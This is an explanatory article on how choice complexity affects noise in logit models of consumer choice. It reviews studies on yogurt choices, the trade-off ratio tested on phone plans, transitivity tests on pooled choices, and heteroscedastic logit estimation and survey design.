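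Conlon and colleagues tried to explain the accuracy of choices instead of the scale, which they considered unsuitable for comparing sets of different sizes. Their accuracy measure is 0 for choosing at random and 1 for always choosing the best option. They calculated one version from the expected utility of the choice and another from the probability of choosing the best yogurt. They regressed accuracy on the complexity measures across the 56 sets, for a consumer with average tastes. The table gives the coefficients, with t-values in brackets.

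| | Utility accuracy | Probability accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mental steps (tens) | 0.002 (0.4) | −0.005 (−0.8) |
| VAR | −0.088 (−3.7) | −0.102 (−3.1) |
| COV | 0.327 (5.0) | 0.289 (3.2) |
| DIF | 0.051 (5.8) | 0.118 (9.7) |

VAR, COV and DIF all had the effects Shugan's model predicts, and the number of mental steps had no significant effect. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people can see how many products and attributes a question has and put in more effort when there are more, but fail to adjust to trade-offs they discover only while answering. The researchers didn't measure effort, so this is a conjecture.

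They conclude that a brand that beats its rivals on many attributes benefits because consumers both like it better and choose it more accurately. A weaker brand would benefit from finding some attributes on which it beats the leader, since this raises VAR, lowers COV and makes consumers more likely to choose it by mistake.

When Conlon and colleagues repeated the regressions for 500 simulated consumers with different tastes, the utility gap had the expected sign for at least 90% of them. The result for mental steps was less clear than for the average consumer. More steps significantly reduced probability accuracy for 41% of the simulated consumers, though Conlon and colleagues call the effect minor.

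### What the yogurt results can support

The utility gap has the strongest effect in the table, but this effect is the least informative about noise. For a choice between two options, both accuracy measures reduce to $2P - 1$, where $P$ is the logit probability of choosing the better option. At a constant scale of 1, a gap of 0.25 gives an accuracy of 0.12 and a gap of 1 gives 0.46. Accuracy therefore rises with the gap in any logit, even one in which difficulty has no effect. Conlon and colleagues computed accuracy and the gap from the same fitted model, so a positive coefficient was close to guaranteed.

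The scale estimates even show the opposite pattern. In the version with a wide range of levels, the scale averaged 1.17 in the three sets where DIF was below 0.1, and 0.66 in the five where it was larger. People chose less consistently than the model predicted in the sets where its estimates made one yogurt clearly better. Perhaps those choices were harder, but the model also assumes that every extra percentage point of fat matters equally. If people care less about going from 3.5% to 7.5% than about going from 0.5% to 3.5%, the model overstates the difference between the yogurts, and the estimated scale falls to compensate.

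The null result for mental steps is also less solid than it looks. People chose more consistently with three attributes than with seven, which suggests that the number of attributes matters. Scale was also higher when there were more yogurts. The count of steps rises with both numbers, so a single coefficient averages over a pattern that goes down and then up, and it comes out near zero. Separate coefficients for options and attributes, as DeShazo and Fermo used, could have shown this.

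VAR, COV and DIF are also hard to separate in these data. In the eight sets that everyone answered, the two yogurts were mirror images, with one having the better level wherever the other had the worse, so DIF determines the other two measures. In the published figures, each increase of 0.1 in DIF comes with a decrease of 0.05 in VAR and an increase of 0.025 in COV, up to rounding. The measures are less closely related across all 56 sets, where the correlation between VAR and COV was 0.66 and Conlon and colleagues report correlations below 0.40 for all other pairs of measures. The regression therefore has to separate the measures largely by comparing different versions of the survey, which also differed in the number of yogurts, the number of attributes or the range of levels.

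If Shugan's model were exactly right, the coefficient on COV would be twice the size of the one on VAR, with the opposite sign. The estimated COV coefficient is 3.7 times the size of the VAR coefficient for utility accuracy and 2.8 times for probability accuracy. Because VAR and COV don't enter in the proportion that makes the zero points cancel, a different choice of zero points for the attributes could have changed the results.

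Swait and Adamowicz objected that each of these measures captures only one component of complexity. Entropy is also incomplete, because it misses the trade-off that COV captures. The difficulty ratings in *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* depended on how attribute complexity combined with the similarity of the options in utility, which gives some support to using both kinds of information.

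## Trade-offs relative to the utility gap

One way to combine the utility gap with the trade-offs between options is to divide the gap by a measure of how much the options differ. A gap of 0.25 then matters much more between two nearly identical buses than between a cheap, slow bus and an expensive, fast one. Psychologists and economists arrived at this ratio by studying what goes wrong in models where only utility matters.

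### Simple scalability

A choice model satisfies simple scalability if the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends only on where the two options lie on a single scale of utility:

$$P(x,y) = F\big(u(x), u(y)\big)$$

where $F$ rises with the first utility and falls with the second. A logit with a constant scale has this property, which is why it gave bus A the same share against B as against D.

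Researchers can test the property without estimating any utilities. In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo showed that it is equivalent to strong transitivity. Under this condition, if people choose $x$ over $y$ at least half the time, and $y$ over $z$ at least half the time, then they choose $x$ over $z$ at least as often as the larger of those two rates. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, retell an old example of why this condition is too strong. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. A second bicycle is identical to the first except that it has a bell, and the child always prefers it to the first. Strong transitivity then requires the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, although adding a bell surely wouldn't settle that choice.

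Tversky and Russo found the same thing when they showed prison inmates in Michigan many pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Since they split evenly between the two smaller rectangles, strong transitivity would require the second figure to be at least 85% too. Other examples cited by He and Natenzon include similar violations in students' choices between lotteries and in female túngara frogs' choices between mating calls.

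### Dividing by a distance

The psychologist Henry Halff proposed a more flexible formula in 1976, known as moderate utility:

$$P(x,y) = F\left(\frac{u(x)-u(y)}{d(x,y)}\right)$$

Here $F$ is an increasing function with $F(0) = 1/2$, and $d$ is a distance between the options. It is the same in both directions, and the distance between two options is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If $F$ is the logistic curve, the model is a logit in which each pair has its own scale, $\mu = 1/d$, so for a given utility gap, the choice is noisier when the options differ more.

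He and Natenzon proved that choices from a finite set of options fit this formula for some utilities and some distance if and only if they satisfy moderate transitivity. If people choose $x$ over $y$ 60% of the time and $y$ over $z$ 80% of the time, strong transitivity requires them to choose $x$ over $z$ at least 80% of the time, while moderate transitivity requires only that they do so more than 60% of the time. The rectangle, lottery and frog examples all satisfy moderate transitivity.

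The theorem doesn't identify the distance, so a researcher needs something more specific. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that moderate transitivity alone is too weak an assumption for estimating choice probabilities meaningfully from pairwise data.

### Shubatt and Yang's ratio

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, a paper they revised in September 2025, derive a particular distance from the idea that trade-offs are what make comparisons hard. In their model, a person doesn't know the values $v_x$ and $v_y$ of two options, but receives a noisy signal about which is higher:

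$$s = \text{sgn}(v_x - v_y) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tau}}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term is +1 if $x$ is better and −1 if $y$ is better, and $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal error. The precision $\tau$ is the ease of comparison. Since the person starts with no reason to favour either option, she takes $x$ if the signal is positive and $y$ if it is negative. She picks the better option with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\tau})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 50% when $\tau$ is 0, 84% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 4.

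Two principles then determine how $\tau$ depends on the options. The similarity principle holds that, for a given utility gap, similar options are easier to compare, because a person can ignore whatever they have in common. This makes $\tau$ an increasing function of the gap divided by a distance. The dominance principle holds that no comparison is easier than one in which one option dominates the other. With a few further conditions, such as continuity, Shubatt and Yang show that $\tau$ must depend on the ratio

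$$R = \frac{|U(x)-U(y)|}{\sum_k |\beta_k (x_k-y_k)|}$$

The numerator is the difference between an option's total advantages and total disadvantages, and the denominator is their sum. $R$ is 1 when there is no trade-off and 0 when the advantages and disadvantages cancel.

Suppose there are two attributes, each with a weight of 1. Option (3,2) has one more unit of utility than (2,2), and (6,0) has one more than (0,5).

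| | (3,2) against (2,2) | (6,0) against (0,5) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility gap | 1 | 1 |
| Logit share of the better option (scale 1) | 73% | 73% |
| Entropy | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| Sum of the differences | 1 | 11 |
| Ratio $R$ | 1 | 1/11 |

The two tasks are equally hard as measured by entropy, although the first can be answered at a glance and the second requires weighing a gain of 6 against a loss of 5. For the buses, the utility gap is 0.25 in all three comparisons, but the ratio is 1 for A against D, 1/7 for A against B, and 1/11 for A against E, the $5 bus that takes 15 minutes.

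The ratio also avoids some problems of the earlier attribute measures. It uses only differences between options, so it is the same whether a researcher counts minutes from 0 or from 25. Doubling every taste weight doesn't change it either, so a researcher needs to know only the weights' relative sizes, whereas entropy also depends on their overall size.

This last property implies that people choose (0,50) over (60,0) as often as they choose (0,5) over (6,0), because the ratio is 1/11 in both cases, even though the gap is 10 in the first and 1 in the second. That would be surprising if the units were thousands of dollars. Perhaps people would make more effort when more is at stake, as in Swait and Adamowicz's model of limited mental effort, but the ratio doesn't account for effort.

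The ratio also depends on what counts as an attribute. Suppose one shop sells a book for $10 plus $1 for shipping, and another sells it for $8 plus $4. The first is $1 cheaper overall. If a customer treats the price and the shipping fee as separate attributes, the ratio is 1/5. If she adds them easily, they count as one attribute and the ratio is 1. Shubatt and Yang define an attribute as something within which comparisons are easy, and show that choice data can in principle reveal how a person groups the features.

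*Random Choice and Differentiation* (He and Natenzon, 2023) instead uses a generalised straight-line distance, in which attributes can contribute in proportions unrelated to their taste weights. Shubatt and Yang object that this version can make a dominated option too attractive. Suppose there are three attributes, each with a weight of 1. The options (4,0,0) and (−1,2,3) are both better than (0,0,0) by 4 units, but their straight-line distances from it are 4 and 3.74. Under this measure, people should therefore choose (−1,2,3) over (0,0,0) more reliably than they choose (4,0,0), even though (−1,2,3) is worse than (0,0,0) on the first attribute. Shubatt and Yang concede that straight-line distance may suit cases where people disagree about whether an attribute is good or bad.

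### Noise or a rule of thumb?

A change of decision rule can lead to exactly the same choices between pairs as the model does, even though the ratio looks like a refinement of the noise-only account. It looks that way because the signal in the model is a noisy impression of which option is better.

Let $G$ be the sum of option $x$'s advantages over $y$ and $L$ the sum of its disadvantages, both in units of utility. Keeping the sign of the gap, the ratio is $(G-L)/(G+L)$. Now suppose that the probability of choosing $x$ rises in a straight line from 0 when the signed ratio is −1 to 1 when it is +1, a special case of the curve that Shubatt and Yang prefer. Then

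$$P(x,y) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{G-L}{G+L} = \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Bus A is ahead of B by 1 unit on fare and behind by 0.75 on time, so A's share is 1/1.75, or 57%.

Commuters who never weigh money against time could produce the same share. Suppose each commuter picks either fare or time at random, with probability proportional to the utility difference between the buses on that attribute, and takes the bus that is better on it. They would pick fare, and therefore bus A, 57% of the time. This is Tversky's elimination by aspects for two buses, which He and Natenzon list among the special cases of moderate utility. We therefore can't tell from a good fit to pairwise choices whether hard trade-offs make people weigh the attributes less accurately or stop weighing them at all.

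### Phone plans with a right answer

Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio on choices between phone plans. Nearly 500 people recruited online each made 50 choices between two plans with two to four attributes, such as a monthly fee and a charge for data. They chose for an imaginary customer whose data usage they knew, and could earn a bonus that depended on how much money the customer saved. In this design, known as induced values, the experimenter fixes the taste weights, so choosing the plan that is more expensive for the customer is a mistake.

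The experiment covered 662 pairs of plans, with an average of 37 choices per pair. When one plan came close to dominating the other, about 5% of choices were wrong. At the lowest ratios, the error rate was about five times as high. Each person saw ten of the questions twice, and people changed their answers more than four times as often at the lowest ratios as at the highest. They were also less certain of their answers when the ratio was low.

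Shubatt and Yang's regression line gives an error rate of 6% at a ratio of 1 and 30% at a ratio of 1/11. A logit with a scale of 1 would give an error rate of 27% for both tasks in the equal-gap example.

If everyone had a 30% chance of going wrong each time a question was asked, independently of their previous answer, 42% of the answers to repeated questions would differ (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The regression line for changed answers gives only 24% at that ratio. More people than independent mistakes would predict must therefore have given the same answer twice, right or wrong. Some may have been better at the task or remembered their first answer. But people who used a shortcut, such as always taking the plan with the lower monthly fee, would also have repeated their mistakes.

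The results were the same when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the gap in value between the plans. This is good evidence that the ratio matters for a given gap. It is much weaker evidence on whether the gap matters for a given ratio, because the experiment used only two gap sizes.

The task was also largely arithmetic. A participant who knew how much data the customer used could calculate each plan's exact cost, and 17.5% of participants reported using a calculator. Excluding them made almost no difference to the results. The task also didn't involve uncertainty about preferences, such as a commuter may have when choosing between buses if she is unsure how much she minds a longer ride.

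Shubatt and Yang compared the ratio's predictions of choices with those of a benchmark that combined several models with a neural network. The benchmark represents the variation in choices that can be predicted from a question's features. The ratio captured 62% of that variation with a two-parameter curve linking ratios to choices, and 70% with a three-parameter curve.

A rival model called relative thinking captured 56%. In that model, a given difference on an attribute counts for less when the options span a wider range on it, so the attributes' effective weights change from one question to the next. The models were closer in the share of all variation in choice rates that they explained. Relative thinking explained 34%, and the two versions of the ratio explained 32% and 36%. Relative thinking and the better version of the ratio together explained 42%, so each accounts for some variation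 that the other misses. This is evidence against explaining these choices by noise alone.

Shubatt and Yang built similar ratios for lotteries and for delayed payments. The distance measures how differently two lotteries distribute their prizes, or how differently two delayed payment options spread money over time. They tested the ratios on nearly 10,000 lottery questions from earlier experiments, with over a million choices, and on 1,097 new questions about delayed payments. The ratios captured over 90% of the predictable variation. But these questions have no right answer, so an "error" means choosing the option with the lower value in a model fitted to everyone's choices. Someone who is unusually patient makes many such errors without being confused. When Shubatt and Yang estimated preferences separately for each person, the error rate still fell as the ratio rose.

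### Larger menus and price lists

With two options, a person in the model is always at least as likely to choose the better option as the worse one despite the noise, but with three or more, the same noise can systematically favour a worse option.

Suppose a person can't tell how $x$ compares with $y$ or $z$, but can see that $y$ is better than $z$. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, knowing this raises the expected value of $y$ to 2/3 and lowers that of $z$ to 1/3, while that of $x$ stays at 1/2. She therefore chooses $y$, even if $x$ is the best of the three. Without $z$, she would have chosen between $x$ and $y$ at random.

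This is a version of the decoy effect, which marketers have known about since the 1980s. A commuter who can't decide between buses A and B may choose A once the timetable also shows D, which is the same as A but more expensive. In the model, her taste weights stay the same, and she is making the best use of the little she knows. An analyst who fitted a standard logit to her choices would attribute the shift to a change in how much she cares about money or time.

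The same reasoning applies to price lists, which economists use to find out what something is worth to a person. She chooses between the item and each of several sums of money, and economists infer her valuation from the point where she switches. If she can't compare the item with money at all, her best guess is that it belongs in the middle of the list. The harder the comparison, the more her answer shifts toward the middle.

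Shubatt and Yang use this to explain a puzzle called preference reversal. One lottery pays $23.50 with a probability of 19%, and another pays $4.75 with a probability of 94%. Both are worth about $4.47 on average. Most people choose the safer lottery when offered the two, but put a higher price on the risky one. In the model, the risky lottery is hard to compare with a sure sum, so people's valuations of it are pulled up towards the middle of the price list, which is $11.75 if the list runs from zero to $23.50. The safer lottery is much more like a sure sum, so people value it fairly accurately.

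If this is right, changing the units of the list should change the result. Shubatt and Yang had 151 people choose between lotteries like these and also value each one separately, with the two parts in random order. Some gave their valuations in money. Others stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as the lottery, which makes the risky lottery the easy one to compare. People favoured the safer lotteries in direct choices, and those who answered in probabilities also valued the safer ones more highly on average. Those who answered in money valued the risky ones more highly. An experiment with 152 people produced the same pattern for delayed payments, such as $8.25 in 30 days against $27 in 750 days. Valuations reversed the direct choices when people stated values in money today, but not when they stated the delay at which $27.50 would be equally good.

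In a third experiment, 300 people each filled in 24 price lists. When they valued lotteries in money, they seemed to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, as people usually do in such experiments. When they stated probabilities instead, the pattern reversed. Changing the units from money to time also reversed the usual finding that people are impatient about short delays and more patient about long ones.

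These reversals are hard to explain if the distortions are a fixed part of people's preferences. They are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, since a habit of switching near the middle of any list might also produce them. But the model explains why the pull should fade for lotteries that are almost certain to pay or almost certain not to, which such a habit would not. Shubatt and Yang don't conclude that one way of asking is better than another, and they accept that some of the impatience may be real.

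### What pooled choices hide

Apart from the experiments with a right answer, much of the evidence against simple scalability comes from pooled choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* includes an example from an experiment with snacks. In the pooled data, 84% of people chose KitKat over M&M's and 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, but only 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. Strong transitivity requires at least 84%. Perhaps KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare. But a population in which everyone has a firm ranking and never hesitates would produce the same figures:

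| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |

The paper sets out a test of whether any such mixture could explain the data. The people in the mixture may choose with some noise, as long as each of them satisfies simple scalability. For three options, the condition is

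$$1 \le P(1,2) + P(2,3) + P(3,1) \le 2$$

A person with a firm ranking can't prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and also 3 to 1, nor can she hold all three opposite preferences. She therefore adds either 1 or 2 to the sum, so the population average must lie between 1 and 2. The snack figures give 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81, which is within this range. If the three rates were instead 90%, 90% and 60%, the sum would be 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, and a mixture of tastes could explain them only if some pairs were harder to compare than others.

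In the snack experiment, 31 participants each chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. When all their choices are treated as one person's, 42% of all sets of three snacks violate strong transitivity, as do 99% of all sets of five. Every one of these sets is consistent with a mixture of tastes. The participants also said ten times whether they preferred Fruit Snacks to a third sweet, and ten times whether they preferred M&M's to it. Of the 31, 26 gave the same answer to each question all ten times, but these 26 disagreed widely with one another. This looks far more like differences in taste than indecision.

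The second data set consists of 192,000 judgements of which of two distorted images looked more like the original. Here 30% of the sets of three violated strong transitivity, but only 0.1% were inconsistent with a mixture of people who see the images differently. For sets of five, the figures were 93% and 0.7%.

A mixture of tastes fits well even though, for five options, it can account for only 4.8% of all possible patterns of choice rates. A model of a single person who finds some pairs harder to compare than others, with no restriction on how the difficulty varies, can account for 11.7%, yet it failed on 26% of the sets of five snacks.

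These results show that the snack and image data don't require differences in difficulty, but they can't show that such differences were absent. The test could not have detected the kind of difficulty in Shubatt and Yang's model. *Is Complexity the Problem?* itself shows that with up to five options, once tastes can differ, adding difficulty that behaves like a distance doesn't allow any new patterns of pooled choices. The paper applied the test only to sets of three, four and five options. The pattern of 90%, 90% and 60% does require differences in difficulty, but it violates moderate transitivity, so a single person who follows Shubatt and Yang's model could not produce it.

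Shubatt and Yang prove that if people never choose a dominated option, a population with different taste weights can reproduce all of their model's pairwise choice probabilities, even if everyone agrees on which direction of each attribute is better. Pooled choices between pairs therefore can't show whether trade-offs make decisions harder or merely divide people with different tastes. The phone plans are better evidence, because people who want to save a customer money can't have different tastes about which plan is cheaper.

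## A logit model whose error variance depends on difficulty

A researcher who has measured the difficulty of each choice task can let the scale of the logit depend on it. The result is a heteroscedastic logit, in which the error variance differs between tasks. Swait and Adamowicz derived it from the ordinary logit with a little algebra. They point out in their 1999 paper that ignoring unequal variances makes a logit's estimates biased as well as less precise.

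### Deriving the model

Let $t$ number the answers in the data, so that each $t$ is one person facing one choice task. The utility of option $i$ is again

$$U_{it} = V_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

In this model, difficulty, $C_t$, affects only the error. The errors are still independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, but their scale is $\mu(C_t)$, so their variance is $\pi^2 / (6\mu(C_t)^2)$. The scale is the same for all options in a choice task but can differ between tasks.

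The person picks the option with the highest utility. Multiplying every utility in the task by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest, so we can multiply them all by the scale:

$$\mu(C_t)\,U_{it} = \mu(C_t)\,V_{it} + \mu(C_t)\,\varepsilon_{it}$$

This helps because of a property listed by Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*: multiplying a Gumbel error of scale $\mu$ by a positive number $a$ gives another Gumbel error, of scale $\mu/a$. Here $a$ is the scale itself, so the new errors have a scale of 1 in every task. They all have the same distribution, which is what the ordinary logit requires, and its formula applies with $\mu(C_t)V_{it}$ in place of $V_{it}$:

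$$P_{it} = \frac{e^{\mu(C_t)V_{it}}}{\sum_j e^{\mu(C_t)V_{jt}}}$$

The argument fails if two options in the same task have different scales. If bus A has a utility of 3 and bus B a utility of 2, multiplying them by 1 and 2 gives 3 and 4, which reverses the ranking. The clogithet command, which fits the model in the statistics program Stata, also requires the variables that explain the error variance to be constant within a choice set, according to Statalist (2006), a mailing list for Stata users.

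To estimate the model, the researcher looks for the taste weights $\beta$ and the difficulty coefficients $\theta$, which determine how $\mu$ depends on $C$, that make the observed answers most probable. If $y_{it}$ is 1 for the option that the person picked and 0 for the others, the log likelihood is

$$\ln L(\beta,\theta) = \sum_t \sum_i y_{it} \ln P_{it} = \sum_t \Big[ \mu(C_t)V_{c_t t} - \ln \sum_j e^{\mu(C_t)V_{jt}} \Big]$$

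where $c_t$ is the chosen option. When $C$ is an entropy computed from a flat prior, it is a fixed number for each task, but in the 1999 version it changes with $\beta$ during the estimation.

### From difficulty to scale

The simplest scale function is

$$\mu(C) = e^{\theta C}$$

The exponential keeps the scale positive for any $\theta$. Sándor and Franses used this form because they assumed that choices only get less accurate as difficulty increases, which means a negative $\theta$. If $\theta$ is −0.5 and $C$ is entropy, the scale is 1 for a task with a certain winner and 0.71 for an exact tie between two buses, so the error variance is twice as large in the tie. With several complexity measures, the exponent becomes a weighted sum of them.

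The exponent has no constant, because a constant would scale every utility by the same factor and could not be separated from the taste weights. The scale is therefore 1 when $C$ is zero, and the estimated weights are in units of the noise in a task with no difficulty.

A linear exponent can't describe noise that rises and then falls. In 1999 Swait and Adamowicz used a quadratic one:

$$\mu(H) = e^{\theta_1 H + \theta_2 H^2}$$

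This curve can turn once, at $H = -\theta_1/2\theta_2$. If $\theta_1$ is negative and $\theta_2$ positive, the scale falls and then rises, so the error variance rises and then falls. (Their 1996 version had two more terms, for cumulative entropy and its square.)

Swait and Adamowicz expected this shape because of their theory of limited mental effort. Since researchers can't observe effort, and they thought response times and self-reports were weak substitutes, they left effort out of the statistical model. The coefficients therefore measure the net effect of the task's difficulty and any extra effort it provokes.

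They argued that when one option dominates, even a person who makes little effort will find it, so the variance is low. At moderate complexity some people try harder than others, and the variance is high. When the options are almost equal in utility, the variance falls again because there is so little difference between them.

The last step is the weakest. Similar utilities mean a small gap in $V$, which the logit already takes into account. With a gap of zero, each of two buses gets half the passengers at any scale. A small gap doesn't imply small errors, and the effort theory arguably implies larger ones, since people have little reason to try hard when the options are almost equal. Near-ties also provide little information about the scale. When the scale is close to 1, a task with a 60/40 split provides only about one-eleventh as much as a task with a 90/10 split.

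Swait and Adamowicz also appealed to the marketing researchers Keller and Staelin, who proposed in 1987 that decision effectiveness follows an inverted U. As a decision becomes more complex, people at first work harder and decide better, but past some point they decide worse. If scale measures effectiveness, it should rise and then fall as complexity increases, and the error variance should do the opposite. Swait and Adamowicz predicted this pattern in 1996, with a positive $\theta_1$ and a negative $\theta_2$. In 1999 they cited the same hypothesis in support of the opposite signs.

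Their two analyses of the same survey choices by moose hunters produced coefficients with opposite signs. They estimated 2.04 and −1.74 in 1996, though neither was individually significant, and −2.06 and 2.90 in 1999. For the 1999 analysis, they replaced the flat prior with estimated taste weights and dropped cumulative entropy.

Keller and Staelin's evidence is also in dispute. *Information Overload and the Nonrobustness of Linear Models* (1989), a comment on their paper, argues that their method could have produced similar results even if consumers could process unlimited information. The quadratic is a convenient, flexible curve, but the theory doesn't settle whether it should be convex or concave.

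### A worked example

For choices among three rental apartments, Swait and Adamowicz estimated $\theta_1 = -1.040$ and $\theta_2 = 1.675$. The effect of these estimates can be illustrated with a choice between two options to which a logit with a scale of 1 would assign probabilities of 90% and 10%.

The utility gap is $\ln 9$, or 2.197, and the entropy is 0.325. The exponent is −1.040 × 0.325 + 1.675 × 0.325², or about −0.161, which gives a scale of 0.851. The scaled gap is 0.851 × 2.197 = 1.870, which gives a logit probability of about 0.866. The table repeats the calculation for other splits.

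| Favourite's share at a scale of 1 | Entropy | Estimated scale | Favourite's share at that scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.948 | 98.7% |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.851 | 86.6% |
| 75% | 0.562 | 0.946 | 73.9% |
| 60% | 0.673 | 1.061 | 60.6% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 1.088 | 50% |

With the taste weights fixed, lowering the scale from 1 to 0.851 reduces the log likelihood slightly each time someone picks the favourite and raises it much more each time someone doesn't. The lower scale therefore fits better if fewer than about 88% of people pick the favourite.

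The error variance peaks at an entropy of 0.310, almost exactly where the 90/10 task falls. This is odd, because nine people in ten would agree in that task and it is hard to call it moderately complex. But the coefficients come from three-option data, where entropy can reach 1.099, while with two options it can't exceed 0.693. Most of the rise in scale happens above 0.693, and in a three-way tie the scale is 2.41. The estimate of $\theta_1$ is also imprecise, with a t-statistic of −1.7. The table therefore illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't predict how people choose between two buses.

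Swait and Adamowicz write that the model keeps the main properties of the ordinary logit, including the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options don't depend on the other options available. This property holds for a given scale, but adding an option changes the entropy and hence the scale. With the apartment coefficients, the odds of choosing bus A over bus B are 1.31 to 1 when they are the only two buses. Adding bus D, whose utility equals B's, raises the scale from 1.08 to 2.36 and the odds to 1.81 to 1. D's resemblance to A doesn't affect this result, since any third bus with the same utility would have the same effect.

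The entropy version also can't separate the easy choice between A and D from the harder one between A and B. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data*, use a scale function that can. For each option, they add up the amounts of utility by which the other options beat it, one attribute at a time, and call the total regret. They divide the smallest regret in the choice set by the average regret to get a number $M$ between 0 and 1, and set

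$$\mu = M^{-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a coefficient to estimate. Bus A loses to B by 0.75 on time and B loses to A by 1 on fare, so $M$ is 0.75/0.875, or 6/7. Against D, bus A has no regret at all. $M$ is then zero and, for any positive $\gamma$, the scale is infinite, so everyone takes A. (In estimation, they use a smoothed version of $M$ that keeps the scale finite.)

For two options, $M$ equals $1 - R$, where $R$ is the ratio that Shubatt and Yang later derived from their two principles. Bliemer and colleagues expected a higher scale when one option dominates, both because people make fewer mistakes and because people with different tastes agree on the best option. A positive $\gamma$ is therefore not enough to conclude that trade-offs confuse people.

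### Why an attribute counts twice

In an ordinary logit, a higher fare makes a bus less attractive, and that is the whole effect. In this model the fare also changes the difficulty of the choice, and with it the scale. For two options with a utility gap of $\Delta = V_A - V_B$, the effect of an attribute $x$ on A's share is

$$\frac{\partial P_A}{\partial x} = P_A P_B \left[ \mu \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial x} + \Delta \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial x} \right]$$

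The first term is the direct effect through utility, and the second is the indirect effect through scale. In Swait and Adamowicz's example, a price increase makes a product more similar to its rivals. The product becomes less attractive, and it may lose further sales if the choice also becomes noisier. The double benefit that Conlon and colleagues described for superior yogurts is the same mechanism in reverse.

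Suppose a bus has a utility 1 unit higher than the only alternative, and a one-dollar fare increase cuts the difference to 0.5. The entropy rises from 0.582 to 0.663. The table shows the bus's share under the linear function used earlier and under the apartment coefficients.

| Scale function | Before | After, if the scale stayed the same | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-0.5H}$ | 67.9% | 59.2% | 58.9% |
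| $e^{-1.040H + 1.675H^2}$ | 72.4% | 61.8% | 62.8% |

With the linear function, the bus loses another third of a percentage point because of the extra difficulty. With the quadratic function, it regains one percentage point, because the estimated scale rises with entropy at these entropies. In a two-option task, the indirect effect always reinforces the direct one if the scale falls with entropy and opposes it if the scale rises.

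The change in scale can even outweigh the direct effect. For purchases of three kinds of yogurt, Swait and Adamowicz estimated coefficients of −5.222 and 6.761. With these values, their formula predicts a 97% share for a yogurt that is 0.5 units of utility better than two equal rivals, but only 80% if it is 1.5 units better. The estimated scale is very high near a three-way tie, and as the yogurt improves and the choice moves away from a tie, the drop in scale more than cancels the gain in utility. A yogurt is unlikely to lose sales this way. The quadratic is probably fitting some other feature of the purchases, and a researcher who uses it should check that better options still get larger predicted shares.

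The choice of complexity measure also matters for willingness to pay. If entropy is calculated with the same taste weights as the utilities, fare and time affect the choice only through $V$. A commuter who values a minute at ten cents is then just as likely to take a bus if it becomes one minute slower and ten cents cheaper. If the scale depends on attribute differences, that change may affect the probability of taking it. Replacing bus B with bus E, which has the same utility but differs more from A, changes the shares even though $V$ stays the same.

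### Designing surveys for the model

If difficulty affects the noise, a researcher can take this into account when choosing the questions. Swait and Adamowicz suggested designing the choice sets, their order and their number around what respondents can cope with. They also warned against using only hard questions, even when those have the lowest estimated variance. For their orange juice survey, they would have preferred entropies from 0.75 to 1.25 rather than from 1.00 to 1.25, because easier questions help to separate tastes from noise.

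Danthurebandara and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. They looked for D-optimal designs, the sets of choice tasks that minimise

$$\text{D-error} = \det\big[I(\beta,\theta)\big]^{-1/(p+2)}$$

Here $I$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely we can expect to estimate the $p$ taste weights and the two difficulty coefficients from the answers. A smaller D-error means more precise estimates overall. Their algorithm starts with a random design, changes one attribute level at a time, and keeps each change that lowers the D-error averaged over plausible parameter values. They ran it 1,500 times for each design to avoid ending up with a poor one. For comparison, they built designs the same way but assumed a constant scale.

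They first compared the D-errors of two designs, each with 15 tasks offering two options described by four three-level attributes. As mentioned earlier, the design that took difficulty into account was at least as efficient as the other under all 88 assumptions about the averages and spread of the true parameters. The comparison used average difficulty coefficients of 1 and −1, so the scale rose and then fell as entropy increased.

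The simulations used the opposite shape, with average coefficients of −1 and 1.7 or −2 and 3, taken from Swait and Adamowicz's estimates. Danthurebandara and colleagues tried four designs like the one above and four smaller ones, each with six tasks of three options and two attributes. For each design, they drew 120 sets of true parameters, simulated the answers of 100 respondents, and measured how far the estimates were from the true values.

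| | Reduction in estimation error |
|---|---|
| Two options, all parameters | 20% to 26% |
| Three options, all parameters | 30% to 36% |
| Three options, taste weights only | 35% to 40% |
| Three options, difficulty coefficients only | 25% to 33% |

These gains are large. Estimation error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a 39% reduction in the error of the taste weights is roughly equivalent to having 2.7 times as many respondents. Part of the gain arises because the comparison designs were not built to estimate the difficulty coefficients.

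The largest gains also come from an unusual kind of survey. Bliemer and colleagues counted the possible choice tasks in which one option is at least as good as every other on every attribute. With three options and two attributes of three levels each, 99.2% of tasks have such an option, and only one distinct task does not. If people prefer higher levels, as Danthurebandara and colleagues assumed on average, at least five of any six different tasks in their small designs have one. Bliemer and colleagues would exclude these tasks because they require no trade-offs, and they propose designs that maximise the same kind of information without them. With two options and four attributes, as in the larger designs, only 38.3% of tasks have such an option, so the smaller gains of 20% to 26% are probably a better guide to ordinary surveys.

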